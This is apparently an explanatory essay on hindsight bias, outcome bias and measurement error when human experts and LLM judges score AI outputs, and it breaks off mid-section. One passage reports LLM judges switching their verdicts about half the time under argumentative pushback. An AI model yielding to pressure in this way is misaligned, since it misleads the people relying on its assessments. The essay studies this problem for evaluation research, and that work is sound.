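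The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second survey, but the control idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each participant's change on the control idea from that participant's change on the AI ideas, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.156 points (P = 0.611). Among ideas that appeared in only one survey, a raw gain of 0.57 points fell to 0.12 after adjustment (P = 0.703).

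After the correction, there is no longer evidence of a gain, but the system may still have improved. The corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.766 to 0.454, which includes the original 0.29. The interval is wide partly because each correction relies on one control idea, and one person's change in score on one idea is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control ideas would have helped, but the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. The correction also assumes that participants' standards moved equally for the AI ideas and the control ideas, which came from published papers and scored substantially higher.

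### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, illustrates it with exam marks. Students with extremely high midterm marks will on average get less extreme marks in the final, although they have not become less able, because part of the first mark was luck that is unlikely to repeat.

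Suppose 100 AI reports all deserve a 6, but reviewers' scores are so erratic that half of the reports get an 8 and half get a 4. A company picks the 50 reports with an 8 and sends them out for review again. About half now get an 8 and half a 4, so their average falls from 8 to 6. If the reviewers had read an incident report between the two reviews, it would seem to have caused the two-point drop.

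Real scores are only partly luck, so they move only part of the way. If the average drift is zero, the expected second score is

group mean + reliability × (first score − group mean).

The table applies this to a group with a mean of 6 and the Duke reliability of 0.586.

| First score | Expected second score | False shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | +1.7 |
| 4 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 7.2 | −0.8 |
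| 10 | 8.3 | −1.7 |

According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a paper in an epidemiology journal, this effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only cases selected by their first measurement. A study of hindsight bias can easily meet both conditions. Its designers might pick failures that reviewers had rated highly and successes they had rated poorly, because those cases are the most surprising. If the failures all started with a score of 8 and the successes with a 4, the failures' scores would fall by about 0.8 points and the successes' scores would rise by as much. The difference of about 1.7 points would look like the effect of knowing the outcome, even if no reviewer had learned it.

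The size of the false shift depends on the group an output belongs to. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to the essay on illusions, makes this objection to treating regression as something that happens to an individual. A report that scored 8 should get a lower score the second time if it comes from a system whose reports average 6, but not if they average 8. Researchers may not know which average applies.

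Researchers who choose outputs by their scores can avoid mistaking regression to the mean for a real shift by collecting a fresh pre-context score from the reviewers in the experiment. They can also select the outputs first and then randomly decide which reviewers receive the context. Scores in the re-rating control will then regress as much as scores in the context group, so comparing the two groups will remove the false shift.

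### How many reviewers an experiment needs

The Duke figures allow a rough calculation of how many reviewers are enough. Suppose researchers want to detect an average shift of 0.5 points with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the shift is real. If each reviewer scores one output twice, the number of reviewers is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.24² / 0.5² ≈ 158.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 63 participants, Zhang and colleagues had 80% power to detect only shifts of about 0.8 points or more. Their non-significant rise of 0.44 is therefore weak evidence that the average drift was zero.

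A comparison with a re-rating control needs more reviewers, because the control group's average shift also contains error. This doubles the variance of the difference, so the experiment needs about 315 reviewers per group, or 630 in total. For a shift of one point, it needs a quarter as many, about 79 per group. These figures assume that the context doesn't make reviewers' changes more varied. If some reviewers react strongly to a failure and others ignore it, the experiment will need more reviewers.

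Researchers can use fewer reviewers if they predict each second score from the first and compare how far the groups depart from the prediction, rather than subtracting the first score from the second. Subtraction carries all the error in the first score into the shift. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the Duke reliability implies about 250 reviewers per group with prediction, compared with 315 with subtraction. Prediction works best with random assignment, since groups that started with different kinds of output may regress towards different averages.

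Few organisations can spare hundreds of radiologists. Asking each one to score more reports could reduce the number needed, but how much depends on why scores change. If each change is specific to one report, such as an overlooked detail or a careless reading, scoring five reports each would cut the number of reviewers needed from 158 to about 32. But a reviewer who has become stricter in general will mark all five reports down, so the extra reports will mostly repeat the same information. If half of the variance came from such general changes, the study would still need about 95 reviewers scoring five reports each, and at least 79 however many reports each scored. The main Duke experiment cannot be used to estimate how much of the variance comes from general changes, because each researcher had only one repeated idea.

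### Experts with different professional standards

Subtracting a reviewer's first score from their second removes any constant leniency or strictness. This doesn't work if different people give the two scores, and two qualified experts can give very different scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses by language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, after practising with them together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation between psychiatrists ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they disagreed more about responses on suicide than about responses on attention-deficit disorder.

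The lowest figure was for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which measures how clearly a response states the AI system's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The average of those two scores is 3, so a developer who trained a system on the averages would train it toward a standard that neither expert held.

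Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three professional frameworks. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, one looked mainly at whether a response would lead somebody to seek help, and one emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. This explanation fits the scores on boundaries well. But the interviews came after the ratings, and only one psychiatrist represented each framework, so it is hard to tell a professional framework from a personal habit.

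Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when people rate the same items twice and agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different views. When they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the ratings may be careless. Their own experiment did not confirm this scheme, because the patterns of agreement did not match experts' judgements of which texts were subjective or ambiguous. Jafari and colleagues could not apply it, since each psychiatrist rated each response only once. By contrast, the nine people who rated 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters.

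Different frameworks could also make experts react differently to the same news. Suppose the psychiatrists learn that a user later came to harm. One who puts safety first might lower a score from 4 to 2, while another who had already given a 2 for a missing disclaimer might leave it there. The average shift would be −1, which matches neither reaction. Researchers can show these differences by publishing each reviewer's shifts alongside the average.

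A change of reviewers can also look like a change in the AI system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed ratings of 2,611 job interviews an AI agent conducted. Two reviewers who rated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the upward trend in raw scores flattened. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent's performance rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August 2026. They could make this adjustment only because the two reviewers had rated several of the same batches.

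### Analysing scores from many reviewers and outputs

Researchers can separate these influences with a mixed-effects model. A simple one treats each shift as a sum:

shift = average drift + context effect + reviewer term + output term + remaining error

The reviewer term allows some people to change their scores more than others, or in a different direction. Without it, the model treats five shifts from one reviewer as if they came from five people. In the example where half of the variance comes from general changes in strictness, 60 reviewers with five outputs each would give a standard error of about 0.22 points. An analysis that counted 300 independent shifts would give 0.13, and an average shift of 0.3 points would then wrongly appear statistically significant.

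The output term is needed for the same reason. If 300 reviewers all score the same three diagnoses, their shifts show quite precisely how the biopsy results affected scores for those three, but much less about other diagnoses, since one of the three may have had an unusually shocking result. If each output appears both with and without the context, the model should also let the context effect vary between outputs. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, conventional power calculations are unsuitable for such designs because they leave out random variation between the items. The calculation that gave 158 reviewers has the same limitation if all of them score the same output.

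Scores near the top of a scale, which have little room to rise, can also make consistent reviewers appear unreliable. Such scores are common. In the job-interview data, the typical category received full marks in more than 90% of recordings. Suppose a reviewer scores 20 outputs twice and gives 18 of them a 5 out of 5 both times. Of the other two, one goes from 4 to 5 and the other from 5 to 4. She has repeated 90% of her scores exactly, but the correlation between the two sets is about zero because her scores barely vary. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two language models likewise gave most messages identical scores on some scales but still had a low ICC. The same effect might partly explain why reliability in the Duke study was only 0.28 for clarity, scored on a three-point scale, and 0.60 for originality, scored on a four-point scale.

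Most quality scores are also ordinal, which means they rank outputs but the steps between scores may not be equal. A 4 and a 5 may separate a fail from a pass, while the difference between an 8 and a 9 may hardly matter to the reviewer. An average shift treats these steps as equal. With only three or four possible scores, researchers can instead use an ordinal model, which estimates how the context changes the probability of each score.

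## What studies of human experts reviewing AI outputs show

Most experiments on how knowing the result affects judgment asked people to judge other people, such as a surgeon or a trainee doctor. Fewer studies have asked experts to judge AI outputs, and the largest tested whether AI systems have good research ideas, not whether reviewers show hindsight bias. We can still learn about hindsight bias from them, but only if we check who gave each score, what that person knew and exactly what the score was for.

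### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared scores for research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. The ideas came from an earlier study of theirs in natural language processing, in which 79 reviewers scored proposals written by human experts and by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the most promising idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know whether each idea came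 from a person or an AI system, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished paper | Change | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
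| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

From proposal to finished paper, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas as proposals and lower as finished papers, but the difference between the finished papers is not significant if each idea counts once. It is significant on every measure except novelty if all 181 reviews are treated as independent. Counting each idea once is safer because four or five reviewers judged each project.

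### Why this is not a measure of hindsight bias

Nineteen names appear in both lists of reviewers that Si and colleagues thank, so only about a third of those who reviewed the papers had also reviewed proposals, and not necessarily for the same ideas. The published comparison uses each idea's average score, so readers can't tell whether any one reviewer changed their mind.

The two groups of reviewers also scored different things. The later group read a paper and its code, and saw an outline of the original idea only near the end of the form, when they had to say how faithfully the paper followed it. For "effectiveness", the proposal reviewers predicted how well the idea would work, while the later group scored how the method had performed in the experiments, so a low score for a method that did no better than existing ones was a correct reading of the results. Nobody asked the later reviewers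 how good the idea had looked beforehand, which is the judgement that hindsight bias distorts.

Some early reviewers scored the proposals assuming they would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." A low score after the experiments failed does not contradict that judgment.

The human ideas are a useful comparison because they went through the same change of reviewers, form and material. If the later reviewers had just been stricter, both kinds of idea should have lost about the same. Unless it is chance, the extra loss of 1.0 to 1.8 points must therefore be related to the AI ideas themselves. Regression to the mean is an unlikely cause, since the ideas were not chosen for their high scores. Either the proposals looked better than they were, or the AI ideas lost more quality when people carried them out. Si and colleagues found one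 way this loss happened. Six AI ideas called for evaluation by human raters, but the researchers used cheaper automatic scoring instead, which reviewers could then criticise. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

Most of the fall looks like justified revision by a later group of reviewers who had better evidence. If predictions of effectiveness had been accurate on average, good and bad surprises would have balanced, as they nearly did for the human ideas.

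The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain that way, because failing doesn't make an idea more similar to earlier work. Reviewers who were disappointed by the results may have marked down novelty as well, which would be outcome bias. But a full paper describes a method in more detail than a proposal does, so reviewers may have recognised that the method was old.

The written comments leave the same doubt. Reviewers of the papers complained of weak comparisons, high computing costs and methods that would not generalise, problems that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these problems must have been visible in the proposals. The experiments may have helped reviewers to see real flaws, or disappointing results may have led them to look for faults, as bad outcomes seem to have done with the supervisors in Rotterdam. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers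 the same paper with better results and counting how many still complained about the computing costs.

Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas runs from −0.48 to 0.32.

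### Scientists who already had their own answer

In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated AI hypotheses on questions they had already worked on. The study collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted from each one the puzzle it addressed, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six AI models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. A filter discarded cases in which the puzzle or background revealed the authors' hypothesis, so an AI hypothesis could not resemble it merely by copying.

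Each author received five AI hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. That is one scientist for every 18 preprints, but Bao and colleagues found no systematic differences between those who replied and those who did not.

The researchers measured the similarity between each AI hypothesis and the author's own with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. They compared each author's ratings only with that author's other ratings, so an author who rated every hypothesis generously would not skew the result. Authors rated hypotheses more similar to their own as more probable (a coefficient of 3.42) and more feasible (2.29) but less novel (−3.15). If the coefficients are in points on the 1-to-9 rating scale, a 0.1 increase in similarity goes with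 a rating about a third of a point higher for probability and a third of a point lower for novelty.

Hindsight bias would produce this pattern. The authors knew how their research had turned out, and scientists mostly publish positive findings, as Bao and colleagues point out. An idea close to a hypothesis that worked may therefore look likely, feasible and rather obvious.

Preference for one's own work could also explain the higher ratings for probability and feasibility. It fits less well with the lower ratings for novelty, since people proud of an idea are unlikely to call it unoriginal, though they might if they were judging what was new to them. The clearest sign of this preference is that authors were more willing to adopt ideas similar to their own work (a coefficient of 1.28), even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of probability, feasibility and novelty. By a rough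 calculation from the published coefficients, this remaining effect accounts for more than half of the link between similarity and willingness to adopt. Some of it may be sensible, because an idea close to an author's own work is easier for that author to use.

Finally, the authors may have been right. If their data supported their hypothesis, a similar one is probably true. They know it is feasible because they have done something like it, and it is less novel because their preprint already contains it. Bao and colleagues asked how probable each hypothesis was, not how probable it would have seemed before the research, so authors who used their results to answer were using relevant evidence.

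### The control group that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a group of experts in the same field who rate the same AI hypotheses but did not write the paper and have seen neither its hypothesis nor its results. If these experts also rated the hypotheses resembling the paper's as more probable, by the same margin, the authors' ratings would need no special explanation. Two more groups would help to explain any difference between the experts' ratings and the authors'.

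| Raters | Know the author's hypothesis? | Know the results? | Judging against their own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who read only the puzzle and background | No | No | No |
| Experts who also read the hypothesis | Yes | No | No |
| Experts who read the whole paper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In each group, researchers would measure how strongly ratings rise with similarity to the author's hypothesis. If the link is stronger among experts who read the whole paper than among those who read only the hypothesis, the difference would come from knowing the results. If the link is stronger still among authors, that would suggest they prefer their own work, although they also know more about the subject than other experts, and researchers can't randomly assign people to have written a paper.

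Knowing the results could strengthen the link for good reasons as well as bad ones. To separate them, researchers could ask experts who read the whole paper how probable the hypothesis would have seemed to someone who hadn't seen the results. If their estimates were higher than those of experts who actually hadn't, that would be hindsight bias.

The puzzle might hint at the hypothesis. A language model wrote it after processing the finished paper, including the results, and may have left out facts that pointed to other hypotheses. The filter looked for sentences that resembled the hypothesis, so it could not catch such omissions. Researchers could avoid this problem by taking the puzzle from a grant proposal that the authors wrote before they had any data.

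### Automated cars judged by what happened next

Experiments on automated driving come closer to isolating the effect of an outcome, although most of their participants were not experts. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with 1,638 participants, partly to see how people judge a car's behaviour after someone has been harmed. In an emergency, the car could brake in its own lane or swerve.

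In the second study in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants were told that the chance of a collision was either 50% for both staying in the lane and swerving, or unknown. They were then told whether a collision had happened. A collision sharply lowered their ratings of how morally acceptable it was to swerve, but barely changed their ratings for staying in the lane.

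The 2021 paper calls this a "hindsight effect", but it is closer to outcome bias because participants rated whether the action was acceptable and did not estimate how likely the collision had been. Participants who knew that the chance of a collision was 50% learned nothing about the risk from the outcome. Those who did not know the chance could reasonably infer from a collision that the risk had been high. But that inference applies to both staying in the lane and swerving, so it doesn't explain why only swerving lost so much approval. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports the explanation that people see staying in the lane as a reasonable default. They may therefore attribute a crash to bad luck if the car stayed in its lane and to a bad choice if it swerved.

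Other studies compare automated cars with human drivers in the same situation. In three experiments reported in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and trusted them less, for the same illegal manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. The outcome of a manoeuvre could also raise or lower people's general acceptance of automated cars. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an accident in identical circumstances. Because the accident was identical, the extra blame is an effect of who was driving and cannot be hindsight bias.

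The two effects may still be connected through what people think the driver could have foreseen. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed the automated car more in five of six scenarios and the human driver much more in the sixth. A follow-up experiment traced the exception to the human driver being more likely to have foreseen the incident. Someone who believes that a machine sees everything will think it could have foreseen almost any accident. Reviewers who judge ex ante quality therefore need to know what the system's sensors could detect, or they may rely on a stereotype.

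### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

In the medical experiments, participants judge a doctor who used an AI system, all knowing that the patient came to harm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed a chest abnormality. One group heard nothing about AI, and the other four heard different accounts of an AI system's involvement. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI system had also missed the problem than if it had flagged it. They were also more lenient if they knew how often the system made mistakes.

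Because the injury never changed, these differences can't be outcome effects. They aren't obviously errors either, because the radiologist had the AI system's warning at the time. How much the warning should count depends on the system's error rate. Suppose 100 of 2,000 scans show a bleed and the system flags 90 of those 100. If it also flags 10% of the 1,900 scans without a bleed, that adds 190 false alarms, and only 90 of its 280 warnings, or 32%, are right. If it flags 1% of them, 90 of its 109 warnings, or 83%, are right. Dismissing a warning is much easier to defend when the false alarm rate is 10%. Jurors who don't hear the error rate know only that the system was right about this patient, which makes it look reliable.

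In a follow-up with 282 participants, a radiologist again dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the jurors found fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI system had, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the system's finding. The miss and the brain damage were the same in both cases. Jurors may have reasoned that two readings show more care, which would be a fair judgement of ex ante quality, but the study did not examine their reasons.

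Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) gave 2,000 American adults one of four cases in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of standard or unusual treatment, and harm followed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*) summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They also note that court-appointed experts decide liability in some legal systems, so findings from lay jurors may not apply there.

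None of these experiments includes a patient who recovered after the same decision, so they show what jurors find blameworthy once harm has happened, but not how much the harm itself adds to the blame. There is reason to expect it adds a good deal in radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it, and it is then hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist had an excuse for missing it. The mammogram experiment suggests that experts might react similarly, because clinicians saw more in a blurred image after they had seen the clear one.

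### Labels that name the author

Context that contains no outcome information can also change reviewers' judgements. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages in English translation from the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. They had the language model GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles, then asked 556 people which of the two passages matched the style better.

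One group saw no labels and chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. A second group saw true labels and chose it 47.8% of the time. Haverals and Martin swapped the labels for a third group, so that the AI passage appeared under Queneau's name, and this group chose it 61.5% of the time. The effect of the labels is the difference between the second and third groups, 13.7 percentage points. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the AI passage's share by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2.

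Neither hindsight bias nor outcome bias can explain the result, because a label does not show whether a passage succeeded. Some participants may have thought it reasonable to trust a celebrated author. Because the labels were "Queneau" and "GPT-4", it is unclear how much of the effect on human participants came from his fame and how much from the difference between a person and a machine.

Si and colleagues hid the source of each idea, so labels cannot explain why the AI ideas' scores fell, unless the reviewers could guess which ideas came from a machine.

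Reviewers can accept more errors when flagging one takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. An experiment on hindsight should therefore require the same amount of work from reviewers who are told of a success and those who are told of a failure. If only those told of a failure have to explain a changed score in writing, some may keep their old score to avoid the work.

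### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have had the same experts score AI outputs before and after learning how they turned out, with a re-rating control. One may exist in another field under different terms. Several studies contain parts of this design. The researchers at Duke rescored an unchanged idea but learned nothing about its success. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers rated a chatbot before and after they knew the result, but they were not experts and there was no proper control group. Si and colleagues had real results and expert reviewers, but most reviewers took part only once.

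The size of hindsight bias in expert reviews of AI outputs is therefore unknown. There is probably some, because physicians show it when they judge colleagues, and lay people think less of an automated car after a collision. But experts may hold AI systems to a different standard and care less about being fair to a machine than to a colleague, so figures from medicine could be too low or too high.

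Si and colleagues have released their data, which would make the missing experiment easier to run. Researchers could select pairs of AI proposals that had similar initial scores but very different results. New reviewers would score a proposal, read one sentence on how the experiments went, and then give separate scores for "now" and "then". A control group would re-rate the proposal without reading that sentence. To detect a one-point effect, about the size of the gap in Rotterdam, each group would need about 79 reviewers if they were as inconsistent as those at Duke. The original proposals had that many reviewers in total, so the experiment would be large but feasible.

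### Grading against a reference answer

Many evaluations of AI systems give the grader a reference answer. This does no harm if the reference is right and the grader only judges whether the output is correct, but it causes problems when the same grader also marks the quality of the reasoning.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 100 patients who each have a 70% probability of pneumonia given their symptoms. It weighs the evidence perfectly and answers pneumonia every time, but in 30 cases the reference answer is something else. If graders behave like the supervisors in Rotterdam, they might take one point off the reasoning score whenever the diagnosis is wrong, which would lower the average score by 0.3 points. A second system that reasons equally well about patients with a 95% probability of pneumonia would lose only 0.05 points. The first system would then seem to reason worse only because its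 cases were harder.

The ratings that Bao and colleagues collected suggest a related problem with open questions. A grader who has just read a reference is like an author who already has a hypothesis. Answers close to the reference may look more plausible than before, and a sound answer that takes a different approach may look less plausible. The score then partly measures agreement with the reference, as Jiang's scoring of ideas by later publications does by design.

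### Reviews that start from known harm

Incident reviewers are in the same position as the mock jurors, since they hear of a case only because something went wrong. Suppose they examine ten runs in which an AI agent damaged a database and find that it had skipped a backup in nine of them. However carefully they read those ten files, they can't tell whether skipping the backup contributed to the damage, because they also need to know how often the agent skips it in harmless runs. If that rate is also 90%, the omission is equally common with and without damage, so finding it in a damaged run doesn't help explain the failure. If the rate is 30%, the omission is three times as common in damaged runs, which is real evidence that it contributed.

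If reviewers react like participants in the experiments on automated cars, they will blame an agent more for the same harm if it departed from the usual procedure than if it had followed that procedure. Developers who expect such reviews therefore have a reason to build systems that follow the usual procedure, even when another action would do less harm on average.

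## Whether automated judges show the same shifts

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the outputs of AI systems or people. LLM judges are convenient for the experiment that nobody seems to have run on human experts. Researchers can send the judge a diagnosis alone, then open a new session and send the same diagnosis with the biopsy result. The second session contains nothing from the first, so the first score can't influence the second. A re-rating control requires only a third session.

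The scores before and after context have to come from separate sessions. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two responses in 100 pairs. The judges almost never changed their choice when asked the same question again or neutrally asked to reconsider. But when a follow-up message in the same conversation argued for the response the judge had rejected, the judge switched 49% of the time. In a further test, the messages favoured a response picked without regard to the judge's first choice. Judges then switched in 19.4% of cases, but they ended up with the favoured response no more often than after a neutral request. They seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the message argued for. If researchers tell a judge mid-conversation that a plan failed and ask for a new score, that score may likewise reflect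 its reaction to being questioned.

Starting a new session doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The training text is unlikely to include a hospital's biopsy result, but it may well include the result of an election or a published experiment. If it does, the judge's score "without context" is already a post-context score, even if the prompt leaves out the result.

### Blind and informed ratings of the same answer

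Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, held answers fixed and changed only what the judge saw. A language model answered a question, read six invented people's answers, and answered again. The six people were all correct, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split. Judges rated the model's final answer from 1 to 5 for factual quality, once with only the question and once with the six people's answers as well. The experiment used 500 questions from each of three public test sets and six judges, two of which rated only one set.

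That set was TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. On it, Mistral-7B rated the same answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. Its coefficient of 0.637 means that six correct answers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9. Ratings from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted in the opposite direction, and those from Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed, so an average over all six judges would have hidden much of this variation.

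The coefficient doesn't account for whether the rated answer agreed with the six people, so the opposite signs don't necessarily mean that Mistral follows the crowd and the others resist it. For example, one judge might raise its rating of a wrong answer because six people gave the same one, while another might raise its rating of a correct answer because it differs from six wrong ones. Both would give higher ratings when the six people were wrong.

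Guerra and colleagues also tested the four judges that rated all three sets on answers already known to be right or wrong. The judges scored these answers with and without the correct answer in view. Showing them the correct answer raised the average rating of right answers from 3.91 to 4.90 and lowered that of wrong answers from 2.32 to 1.60. These large shifts made the scores more accurate. They were justified because the judges had to rate factual quality, and the correct answer is direct evidence of it.

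### Reference answers that conflict with training

The correct answer helped those judges, but judges do not always accept the answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference, which might name someone who had never played football as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper. Each judge graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. The table shows five judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly. For SciQ, the wrong references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

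| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |

A judge would have 50% accuracy if it rejected every answer and 0% if it ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge. Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the wrong reference. They did better when the wrong reference was plausible, with GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ falling only to 77.1%.

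To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the loss of accuracy, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges probably had not simply misunderstood the task. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer. This holds within some model families, but GPT-5's small losses suggest that newer judges may follow the reference much better.

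Fischhoff's participants rated even false endings as more probable once they had read them. Many of these judges instead held to what they had learned earlier. They may have treated an absurd reference as a mistake, as people do with an answer that researchers have discredited. That could be useful when the reference is wrong, for example because a panel of specialists misread an X-ray. It is a problem for experiments that give judges false results, because a judge's score may stay the same either because the judge resisted outcome bias or because it didn't accept the result.

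### Earlier scores left in view

An earlier score is harder to check against a model's own knowledge. Companies often have an LLM judge score a text, send it back for revision and score it again, with the first score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing the first score affects the second. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, a note said the text was a revision and gave an invented earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark.

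The note lowered the average rating from seven of the eight judges, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The estimated effect on the eighth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was close to zero. Ratings of code changed much less than ratings of summaries, stories and factual answers. Every invented score was a fail, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would have raised the ratings.

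For one story, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with 93% probability when there was no note about an earlier version, and a 4 almost every time when there was one. The rating was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the score itself had lowered the rating, 1.0 should have lowered it more, so the judge may instead have responded to being told that an earlier version had failed. On one summary, however, lower earlier scores did lead to lower ratings, so the score seems to matter in some cases. The note also gave the attempt number, which could account for part of the drop.

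A second test used 441 advertising messages that people had labelled as permitted or not. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it could see it. For the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. These figures are better evidence of harm than the ratings of texts, because GPT-4.1's judgements could be checked against the human labels.

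A warning to disregard earlier labels prevented the loss of accuracy in the 219 messages. It did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. The note lowered the rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Without the note, the warning raised the rating from 4.25 to 4.50. A researcher who compared the warned judge's rating with the note (4.04) to the unwarned judge's rating without it (4.25) might therefore wrongly conclude that the warning had halved the effect. Researchers who test a remedy need to apply it to the control condition too.

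The experiment also shows that repeated calls to a judge don't make up for a small number of texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 24,000 calls to each judge, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall in Claude's scores still runs from 0.25 to 1.14 points because they used only 20 texts.

### Results the model learned in training

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest way to deal with knowledge from training, which is to tell the model to ignore it. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The rest were settled after all the cutoffs.

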